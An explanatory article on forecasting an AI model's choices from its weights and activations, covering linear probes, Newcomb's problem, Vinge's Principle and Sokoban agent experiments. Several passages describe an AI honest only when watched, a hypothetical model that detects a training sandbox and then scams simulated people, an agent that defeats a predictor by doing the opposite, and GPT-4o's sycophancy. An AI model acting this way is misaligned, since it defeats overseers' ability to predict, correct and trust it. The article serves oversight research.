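# Predicting an AI Model's Choices from Its Weights and Activations

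## What a predictor can read from a model, and when

Predicting an AI model's choices from its weights and activations means forecasting what the model will do by examining the numbers inside it, as well as its input and output text. The subject is mostly part of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Part of it comes from decision theory, where philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice.

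Suppose a language model is better at programming than anyone on its developer's staff and will soon work as an agent inside the company's systems. At some point it will either ask for permission or go ahead without it. The staff cannot forecast which by asking what they would do in its place, because the model may find options that they miss. But they have white-box access, which means they can read all the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Customers have black-box access, so they see only inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls accurate prediction in new situations difficult, "arguably impossible", without an understanding of the internals. Whether an overseer less capable than the model can use the internals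 to make such predictions is a separate, harder question.

### Newcomb's problem

In a standard problem in decision theory, the payoff depends on such a forecast. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both brings 1,000 dollars more, so the principle of dominance favours two boxes. But people who take one box nearly always find the million. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that, for a chooser who is 95% confident in the prediction, taking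 one box is worth £950,000 on average and taking both is worth £51,000. Evidential decision theory recommends one box because it values an act by what it indicates about the world, while causal decision theory recommends two because it values an act by what it brings about.

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced the predictor as a being with a superb track record, perhaps from another planet, and his opening description gives no method. In the textbook's version, a demon scanned the chooser's brain the night before. The method matters because a predictor can be accurate without its forecasts depending on the chooser. Suppose that 90 choosers in 100 take one box, and that the predictor examines nobody and always predicts one box. It is right 90% of the time, but it fills the opaque box for everyone, and the ten who take both boxes get $1,001,000 each.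 With that predictor, a choice carries no information about what is in the box. A predictor that reads the state that will produce the choice makes forecasts that vary with the chooser, and the two decision theories recommend different choices only when forecasts vary in this way. Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can scan them, much as the demon scanned the brain, and can also copy them, as often as they like.

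### Weights, activations and the linear probe

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each identifier into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a linear step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system then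 uses a sampling rule to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations exist only while the model runs. Most of the probes discussed here read the residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes it as the running sum of the outputs of all previous layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A 200-token prompt therefore produces about 26 million numbers across the model's 32 layers.

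A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to forecast whether a reasoning model, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers, would call an external tool such as a search function. They ran the model on many requests, recorded the activation vector $x$ at one layer and one token position, and labelled each run $y=1$ if the model went on to call a tool and $y=0$ if it did not. The probe is a logistic regression. With the offset $b$ that Tsatsos includes in his, its output is

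$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $b$ and $w$, which has one entry for each coordinate of $x$, to lower the loss $-[y\log\hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})]$. This loss grows steeply as $\hat{y}$ approaches the wrong label. Esakkiraja and colleagues then count $\hat{y} \geq 0.5$ as a forecast of "tool".

As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and training ends with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. A new request produces the activation $(1.5,\,0.5)$. Its score is $3-0.5-0.5=2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the probe predicts a tool call. Another request produces $(0.2,\,0.9)$, which scores $-1$, and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27, so the probe predicts no tool call. A third activation, $(2.5,\,2.5)$, is far from the first but also scores 2, because the difference between them is perpendicular to $w$ and the score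 depends only on the activation's component along $w$.

An overseer can use a probe without understanding how the model reaches its choice. A few hundred labelled examples can be enough, according to Tsatsos, and each reading then takes one multiplication. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find only what somebody has already defined well enough to build a dataset for. Someone must have watched the model make this kind of choice before, or constructed examples that resemble it closely enough. A researcher who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best one will also overstate what the probe can do. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

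### Four moments for a reading

A predictor can read a model at several points before the model makes a choice. At later points, less about the choice is undecided, and there is less time to act on the prediction.

Before any input arrives, a predictor has only the weights. They determine the model's output probabilities for every possible prompt, but there are far too many prompts to list, and the predictor doesn't know which one will come. A forecast at this stage therefore has to cover a whole class of inputs, for example by saying that the model will never do a certain thing on any input of a given kind. Proving such a statement is called formal verification, and Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that it was well beyond reach for large, general models. The closest example they could cite was a proof, achieved with great difficulty, of accuracy bounds for a single-layer network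 trained on a synthetic task. They think weaker claims are more feasible. If researchers could list all of a network's components and found none that dealt with bioweapons, the model could probably not explain how to build one. But a developer could not use this finding about ability to predict which of two available options the model will choose.

A pre-generation readout is a probe's prediction after the model has processed the prompt but before it has written a word. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reads the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning starts. Its probe is even simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the direction from the average activation of runs that ended in "no" to the average of those that ended in "yes", and measures how closely a new activation points along it.

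Even after the model has read the prompt, its answer can still depend on chance, because developers usually run models with some randomness in the sampling rule. Let $p$ be the probability, over the random draws, that the model chooses option A after this prompt. A predictor who knows $p$ exactly, but not the draws, can be right at most $\max(p,\,1-p)$ of the time, which is 70% if $p=0.7$. Better interpretability can't raise that limit, so the sensible target is $p$ itself or the whole distribution of answers. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) samples several answers to each prompt and trains a second network to forecast, from the prompt's activations, either the average activation of those answers or their distribution. Such a forecast holds for only one sampling rule and covers only the initial context. An agent goes on to read web pages, tool outputs and user replies,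 so activations recorded after its initial instructions may help a lot in predicting its first step but very little in predicting a choice prompted by an email hours later.

As a model writes its chain of thought, the reasoning text before its answer, each sentence removes some of the randomness in the outcome, because tokens already sampled become fixed input for the rest. Esakkiraja and colleagues read activations at set fractions of the reasoning, from 5% to 75% of the way through. This works for research, but not for a live monitor, because the total length is unknown until the reasoning ends. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead takes a reading at the end of each sentence and gives the probe only the most recent sentences up to that point, so the probe can run while the model writes. It classifies each moment as "no guess yet", "intermediate guess" or "final guess". The remaining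 reasoning can still overturn whatever a probe finds midway. A person can also read the text at this stage, so the activations are useful only if they add information to it.

The last chance to predict a model's choice comes after it finishes reasoning and before it writes the choice. If the choice depends on a single token, the predictor hardly needs a probe, because the model's final step gives the probability of each option, and only one random draw remains. An automatic system can block an action in that interval, but it is too short for a person to do so.

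### Forecasts, detections and copies

A forecast comes before the model has expressed its choice, while a detection classifies something the model has already written or done. Researchers who mean to forecast can easily end up detecting by accident. For example, Esakkiraja and colleagues also take readings at the first token after the reasoning, where the activation already has that token as its input. The time at which researchers record an activation matters less than its position in the text. Esakkiraja and colleagues collect theirs afterwards, by running the finished text through the model once. This is valid because in such models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

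He and Jiralerspong compare the two tasks, using one probe that reads only the prompt's activations and another that reads those of the generated answer. Results from the second probe are weak evidence of how well the first kind works. A detector that reads the answer can stop a deceptive message before it reaches a user, but a Newcomb predictor can't use it, because the predictor has to fill the box before the model answers. Tsatsos's probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but doesn't predict what the model will do with them.

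The developer can more simply run a copy of the model on tomorrow's prompt and see what it does. This takes no interpretability, and even the weakest overseer can do it. With the same random seed, software and hardware, the copy should reproduce the answer. Without the seed, a hundred runs give an estimate of $p$. Reading the internals therefore has to offer something that copying does not, possibly a saving in computation. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, the developer needs tens of thousands of runs to have a good chance of seeing it. According to He and Jiralerspong, sampling also gives no warning before the sampled behaviour occurs.

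The copy also needs the inputs that the model will receive. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares two ways to predict the actions of agents that learn from reward. One reads the agent's inner state. The other trains a world model, a network that imitates the agent's surroundings, and lets the agent act inside it. The simulation helps only if it is accurate, and it has to supply the same raw input that the agent would receive, which is hard when that input is, for example, a self-driving car's camera images. Incoming emails from other people seem no easier to simulate. Reading the inner state doesn't require a simulation, but it can reveal only what the state contains at the time.

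### What counts as a good prediction

We can't judge a probe's accuracy without the base rate, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs. If the model takes the harmful option once in 100 runs, a probe that is right on 95% of runs is less accurate than a predictor that always answers "harmless", which is right on 99%.

For this reason many studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run in which the behaviour occurred than to a randomly chosen run in which it did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. If three positive runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three negative runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Because the AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it can make a probe for rare behaviour look more useful than it is. For example,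 if 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful and a probe flags 90 of those and 5% of the rest, 495 of its 585 flags are false alarms.

A high AUROC can also come from the prompt alone. If every request that leads to a tool call contains the word "weather", a word counter will forecast the calls as well as any probe. A text-only baseline, which gets the same text as the model but none of its activations, can check for this. Tsatsos uses the same logistic regression with word counts in place of activations, and tests both versions on prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Why2Speak* makes this comparison because, without it, a researcher may mistake predictable features of the input for a decision that the model has already made. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the comparison fair by giving both predictors the same training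 and test stories and the same targets, and by ending the text at the exact character where the activation was recorded. Even then, a better result for the probe shows only that it beat that particular text predictor. The activations at the end of a prompt follow entirely from the prompt and the weights, so a text predictor as good as the model itself could in principle recover everything in them.

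Even if a probe predicts better than the text alone, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Steering tests for that connection. Esakkiraja and colleagues average the activations separately for tool runs and no-tool runs, take the difference $v=\mu_+-\mu_-$, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs: $h'=h+\alpha v$. In the two-number example, let the averages be $(1.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,1)$, so that $v=(1,\,-0.5)$. Adding $v$ once to the "no tool" activation $(0.2,\,0.9)$ gives $(1.2,\,0.4)$ and raises the probe's output from 0.27 to 0.82. This increase follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment must check whether the model then calls the tool. A predictor doesn't need a causal link as long as the correlation holds, and Sharkey and colleagues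 allow that this is sometimes acceptable. However, a merely correlated signal can fail without warning on inputs unlike the training examples.

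## Whether a weaker predictor can anticipate a stronger agent in theory

### Vinge's Principle

The best-known argument that a weaker predictor cannot forecast a stronger agent came from writing fiction. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a mind far beyond his own, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what such a character would do, an author would have to be as clever as the character. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

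The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must be unable to predict some of its moves. This includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they made it a better player than themselves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

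The conclusion applies only to exact and consistent prediction. Someone who foresees 90% of Deep Blue's moves can still be a much weaker player, because they will get about four wrong in a 40-move game, and one bad move can lose it. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random forecasts are possible. The principle also fails in very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best play and no machine can improve on it.

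In chess, the result of the game can be easier to predict than the next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue and assign a probability to each of its possible moves. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue improves your chances. Knowing that Deep Blue aims to win helps you predict the result, even though it doesn't tell you which move Deep Blue will make.

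Many of an overseer's questions are coarse in this way, such as whether a model will accept an offer or ask for permission. But a question with only two options can still be hard. If a model decides whether to buy or sell each share on an exchange, anyone who could predict every decision could trade as well as the model. Vinge's Principle applies fully there, because the right answer depends on things the weaker party can't work out. It applies much less when the answer depends on a disposition the weaker party can understand. For example, you can predict that a colleague will refuse a bribe without being able to do her job. Newcomb's problem is more like the bribe than the trades, since anyone can understand both options.

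But predicting from a disposition requires knowing the disposition. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion by which it chose moves. Nobody writes such a criterion into a trained neural network. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI risk, imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to prefer red. When it gets hold of some red paint outside, it starts painting the ground.

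Watching the robot in the labyrinth for longer might not have helped. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two causal models an AI might have of its surroundings. Both fit everything an observer has seen, but if someone intervenes to fix one variable, the best decision is $d=1$ under one model and $d=0$ under the other. An observer who has seen only the AI's behaviour before the intervention cannot tell which decision it will make. Similarly, a record of honesty under supervision fits both an AI that is always honest and one that is honest only when someone is checking. This is a good reason to examine an AI's weights and activations, provided that the difference is visible there.

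### Borrowing the agent's own computation

In Arbital's version of the principle, the programmers can't predict Deep Blue's moves "without machine aid", which is an important qualification. A reader commenting on the entry asks whether a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle, someone with no talent for chess could, although it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Someone could also read the move from the computer's memory just before it appeared on the screen. This person would predict Deep Blue perfectly and could win games by playing those moves, but would be no better at chess. Yampolskiy's proof fails here because being able to produce the same decisions as a system doesn't make someone as smart as the system if the system computed them.

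The argument for a white-box exception to Vinge's Principle is that a predictor with access to the activations can use the agent's computation instead of reproducing it. For example, a probe that forecasts whether a model will call a search tool doesn't have to determine whether a search would be useful. The model has already processed the request, so the probe only has to distinguish the activations that precede a search from those that don't. The overseer's intelligence matters mainly in choosing what to predict and labelling the examples.

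A predictor can get from an agent's internal state only what the agent has already computed. A chess program that searches deeper the longer it runs may prefer a knight move after one second and a queen sacrifice after a minute, so a predictor that reads its memory after one second will find the knight move. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) notes that even a system that knows its decision algorithm and all its inputs exactly may be unable to derive its decision without running the algorithm. When a language model has read a hard question but not yet reasoned about it, its activations may contain no decision that a probe could detect.

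A model's activations may determine its choice even when a simple predictor can't extract that choice from them. Suppose that a model will accept an offer only if the middle digit of the product of two 40-digit numbers is even. Once the model has read both numbers, its choice is fixed, assuming that it multiplies correctly. But if it hasn't yet done the multiplication, a linear probe won't find the answer in those activations, because the probe only takes a weighted sum of them. Real choices rarely depend on a calculation this awkward.

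An agent's current activations don't determine a choice that depends on inputs it hasn't received. For example, if an agent negotiating a sale will accept any bid above $500, no reading of its activations before the bid arrives can reveal whether it will accept. A reading might still reveal the threshold. The overseer could then predict that the agent will accept if the bid is above $500, and separately estimate how likely such a bid is. To get this prediction from a probe, researchers would have to train it to read the threshold itself, because a probe trained only on past acceptances may instead learn how generous past buyers were.

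### How much of an early reading survives deliberation

A simple model shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an agent starts out favouring one of two options, deliberates, and then chooses. A probe correctly reads which option the agent favours at the start with probability $p$. With probability $s$, the agent still favours that option after deliberating and chooses it; otherwise it switches to the other. The predictor forecasts whichever option the probe reads.

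The forecast is right if the probe was right and the tendency survived, which has probability $ps$ when the two kinds of error are independent. It is also right, by luck, if the probe was wrong and the agent then changed its mind, with probability $(1-p)(1-s)$. The total accuracy is therefore

$$A = ps + (1-p)(1-s).$$

With $p=0.95$ and $s=0.80$, this is $0.76+0.01=0.77$. A probe that reads the early state almost perfectly gives a forecast that is wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Rearranging the formula shows why:

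$$A-\tfrac{1}{2} = 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The forecast's advantage over a coin toss is proportional to both the probe's advantage and the tendency's. Perfecting the probe would raise the accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.80. Reading the agent later, when the tendency has a 0.95 chance of surviving, would raise it to about 0.91 but leave less time to act. If $s=0.5$, the early tendency is useless however well the probe reads it. If $s$ is below one half, a predictor who knows this can reverse the forecast, so an agent that abandons its first inclination 80% of the time is as predictable as one that keeps it 80% of the time.

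An agent that rarely changes its mind can still have an $s$ of 0.80. Suppose an agent reconsiders five times, and each time keeps its current leaning with probability 0.95. It will end with its original leaning with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^5$, or about 0.80. After forty reconsiderations, that probability falls to 0.51. If agents behave at all like this, a reading at the start of a long task will be little help in predicting a choice near its end.

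The independence assumption is probably wrong, and the error could go in either direction. Weak tendencies may be both harder to read and easier to overturn. Suppose half the cases are firm, with $p=s=1$, and half are wavering, with $p=0.9$ and $s=0.6$. The averages are still 0.95 and 0.80, but the overall accuracy is 0.79. More usefully, a predictor who can tell the two groups apart can forecast only the firm cases and always be right about them. If deliberation instead overturns the tendencies that are easiest to read, so that half the cases have $p=1$ and $s=0.6$ and the other half have $p=0.9$ and $s=1$, the accuracy drops to 0.75. Theory can't determine $s$, so it has to be measured in experiments that follow early decisions through to the final answer.

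### Whether anything is cheaper than running the agent

Some pessimists think that an overseer can't skip any of the agent's deliberation. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, bases this view on what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead, but ecologists have no such formula for an invasive species, because too many interactions affect the result. The essay argues that advanced AI will resemble the ecosystem, so the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in the exact environment where it will act. It cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain that, by the essay's account, "crashed and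 burned".

*AI and World Models* (2026) goes further, claiming that the only way to predict what a neural network does with certain inputs is to run it on those exact inputs, and that a network that passes a test has passed that one test "and nothing more". The second claim is too strong. If a network gives acceptable results on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will face, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 0.3%, because a network with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. This reasoning no longer applies if the network later faces inputs of a different kind.

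If the first claim is true, prediction requires a certain amount of computing power, which an overseer may have. Aaronson (2013) observes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. In complexity theory, for instance, a program that takes $n^{2.0001}$ steps can simulate any program that takes $n^2$. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) instead emphasizes that simulating a decision process is strictly harder than going through it. The two points are compatible for an overseer, since a company whose staff are less capable than its model can still have more computers than one copy of the model needs. Aaronson's concern about predicting people is that Alice may be physically unable to gather enough information about Bob's brain without destroying it. A developer who has the model's weights doesn't face that obstacle.

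Using a probe is more ambitious, because it has to predict the agent's choice after only the first part of the agent's computation. If the rest is irreducible, a probe can't predict the agent's exact words, but it may still predict a single yes or no. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules, in which some computationally irreducible processes became predictable when described at a coarser level. Beth, a commenter on the 2022 essay, objects that its argument would also apply to people, who are complicated but whom we still predict usefully from their goals, habits and knowledge.

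Another commenter, Erik, gives a hypothetical example of a coarse forecast from a model's internals. In it, researchers find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in a training sandbox. When they change that computation's output, the model starts trying to scam simulated people out of money. The researchers would know something important about how the model will act after release without predicting any of its sentences. Erik calls this example unrealistically optimistic but sees nothing in the irreducibility argument that rules it out.

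The essay's author accepts that coarse models can work, but replies that researchers who infer intent from internal data rely on assumptions that may not hold in an unfamiliar environment. This objection is better than irreducibility, and it applies to any probe trained on past examples. One commenter answers that no science outside fundamental physics can guarantee predictions in new conditions, and that some sciences, such as chemistry, do much better than others, such as ecology. The commenter Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, sees reasons to hope that neural networks will be easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every activation exactly, repeat an experiment on identical copies and intervene wherever they like. These advantages make it easier to test whether a forecast generalises, but they don't make it do so.

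### Whether a simple predictor can exist

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the task of forecasting what an AI system will do the "prediction problem". They consider it more fundamental than alignment, because nobody can tell whether a system's values match ours without knowing what it will tend to do. They suspect the problem has no solution, but they don't base this on the theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Earlier writers used that theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning shows no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

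In their own argument, they assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before going through it. Now suppose someone has a safety predictor for the system that is much simpler than the system itself. A sufficiently intelligent system can run any program much simpler than itself, so it could run the predictor on itself and learn the result without deliberating. This contradicts the assumption, so such a predictor can't exist.

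Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument covers only predictions made "with certainty". They concede that a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through, and that their argument therefore doesn't apply to probabilistic forecasts. A probe produces only probabilistic forecasts. They also allow that an outsider with enough knowledge of someone's brain states could in principle predict a choice between pasta and ratatouille. The argument also doesn't apply to a probe because the probe needs activations that the system computes while it deliberates, so a system that applied the probe to itself would still have to do that part of the deliberation first.

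They raise two objections to probabilistic forecasts. The first is that when the stakes are this high, a forecast should come with a provable margin of error, and nobody knows how to prove one for such systems. This objection holds, because a probe's 95% accuracy on a test set doesn't bound its errors elsewhere. The second relies on the good regulator theorem from cybernetics, which they take to mean that anything controlling a system under random disturbance must have the same structure as that system. The controller would then be as complex as the AI and would need predicting just as much. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees though it is much simpler than the room, and an overseer who wants to forecast one choice needs to track even less than a controller does.

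In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticize mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into the neurons and circuits responsible for each task. They doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Compression also discards unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also note that sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a small number of active features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

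An overseer can accept most of this and still use probes, because forecasting one choice doesn't require an explanation of the model. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, a linear probe has 4,097 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, and they think this level of analysis is often enough to predict a complex system's behaviour. But their point about unusual cases also counts against probes, because a probe trained on thousands of ordinary decisions may have learned nothing about the unusual one that matters.

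Others defend the larger ambition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. But he admits that, as of August 2025, interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it through further training and changes to its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody had detected the problem beforehand by analysing the model's activations.

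### Predicting a Newcomb choice

Aaronson argues that a choice between one box and two is about as hard to predict as any choice, because you could base it on anything, such as whether the name of some obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. A predictor who can reliably forecast your choice must therefore know nearly everything about you. Aaronson calls the problem "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it is enough to solve every other problem in the class. The predictor would need a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of you. Aaronson uses this to justify taking one box. As you deliberate, you can't rule out that you are the simulation, in which case your decision causes the box to be filled or left empty.

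A commenter on Aaronson's earlier blog post about this solution, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, doubted that prediction requires complete emulation. People could base their choice on a friend's name, but perhaps few do. If three choosers in 100 decide that way, a predictor that knows nothing about their friends will still get about half of those three right, and if it is right about the other 97, its accuracy is 98.5%. Aaronson's own essay gives examples of partial prediction without a copy. In one experiment, researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. Aaronson also wrote a crude program that used only people's earlier keystrokes to predict whether they would type G or H next, and it was right about 70% of the time. The claim that prediction requires complete emulation is therefore plausible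 for near-perfect prediction but false for modest accuracy. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) draws the same distinction.

The developer of an AI model already has a second copy of it and can run that copy on the same inputs, even if no simpler method would predict the model's choice. An overseer who reads the copy's activations partway through the run is assuming that this particular choice is easier than "you-complete", meaning it can be predicted without simulating the model in full. That assumption is reasonable for a model that nearly always takes one box, but probably wrong for one that bases its decision on a long calculation.

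An agent that learns the prediction and does the opposite will defeat any predictor. If the overseer tells it "you will accept", it declines, and if the overseer tells it "you will decline", it accepts. Neither announcement can be right, even if the overseer knows exactly how the agent will respond to each. Aaronson suggests that the predictor, Alice, can seal her prediction in an envelope that the agent, Bob, opens only after he has chosen. She can also send him an encrypted version and hold back the key until then. The prediction can then be accurate, and Alice can prove that she made it in advance. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box hides the prediction in the same way. An overseer would have to keep the probe's output out of everything the model reads before it chooses, and prevent the model from running the probe itself. *The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and recommends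 that researchers keep their interpretability plans off the internet and out of training data, and make sure that a model can't inspect its own internal data.

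## Experiments on game-playing agents and small networks

### Four agents that play Sokoban

Games are convenient for testing whether an agent's internals help to forecast its choices, because the rules are fixed, each turn offers few options, and researchers can record tens of thousands of choices. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger made what they believe was the first formal comparison of how predictable different kinds of agent are. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in a small warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

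They trained four agents for 25 million steps each. MuZero has a world model of the game, and before each move it tries out sequences of moves in that model using a search procedure that its programmers wrote. Thinker also has a world model but learns for itself how to search with it. DRC is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. It has neither a world model nor a search procedure, yet it behaves as if it plans, solving more levels when it has extra time to compute. IMPALA is a standard agent of a type that usually does badly at games that require planning.

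The predictor, a separate neural network, received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen, and forecast the agent's next five moves. A forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right. Baseline predictors received nothing else, while others also received part of the agent's inner state. For MuZero this was the sequence of moves its search had visited most often, for Thinker it was everything the agent had tried in its world model, and for DRC and IMPALA it was hidden activations. The agents always took their top-rated move, so sampling randomness didn't limit the predictors' accuracy.

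With 50,000 steps of training data, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy from 40% to 87%. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, the error rate per move would have fallen from about 17% to under 3%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA improved accuracy only moderately.

The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignore the blue square because it has no effect on their reward. If so, this would be a problem for overseers, who often want to know about side effects. For example, a cleaning robot may have no internal record of the cable it is about to pull out of the wall.

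IMPALA's activations improved the action forecasts even though IMPALA isn't thought to plan. The activations may contain some information about future moves, or they may just represent the board in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations for either IMPALA or DRC.

For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also simulated the agent for five steps in a world model and gave the predictor a record of those steps. The resulting forecasts of both moves and the blue square were even better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one did.

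They then made the world model worse in three ways. First, they made it much smaller, and it began to let boxes pass through walls. Second, they had the game ignore a quarter of the agent's moves at random, which a deterministic world model can't predict. Third, they had the game display the player up to one square away from its true position. Plan-based forecasts of moves generally lost less accuracy than simulation-based ones, but the results for the blue square were mixed. Chung and colleagues point out that a planner can form a usable plan without predicting every detail of the board, while a simulated agent that sees a garbled board may face a situation unlike any in its training and behave oddly.

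In this comparison, the plans came from MuZero and Thinker while the simulations were of DRC and IMPALA, so some of the difference may come from the agents. The researchers didn't simulate the two planners, partly because a planner looks ahead at every simulated step, so the world model would have to run twice as far. The results also come from a single game and extend only five moves ahead.

### Plans inside an agent that has no planner

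In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DRC agent's activations contain a plan. The network keeps 32 activations per layer for each of the 64 squares on the board. The researchers guessed that these might record what the agent will do on that square. They trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, if it ever does either. The correct answers depend on everything the agent does until the level ends.

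Each probe reads the activations for one square and chooses among up, down, left, right and never. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to solve the level itself. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers scored each of the five answers separately, counting both misses and false alarms, and averaged the scores instead of relying on plain accuracy. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board itself. When the activation probes' answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

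These routes change while the agent computes. In one level, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one. In another, it switched the target for one of the boxes. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' forecasts became more accurate over those rounds because the agent was still forming its plan in the early ones.

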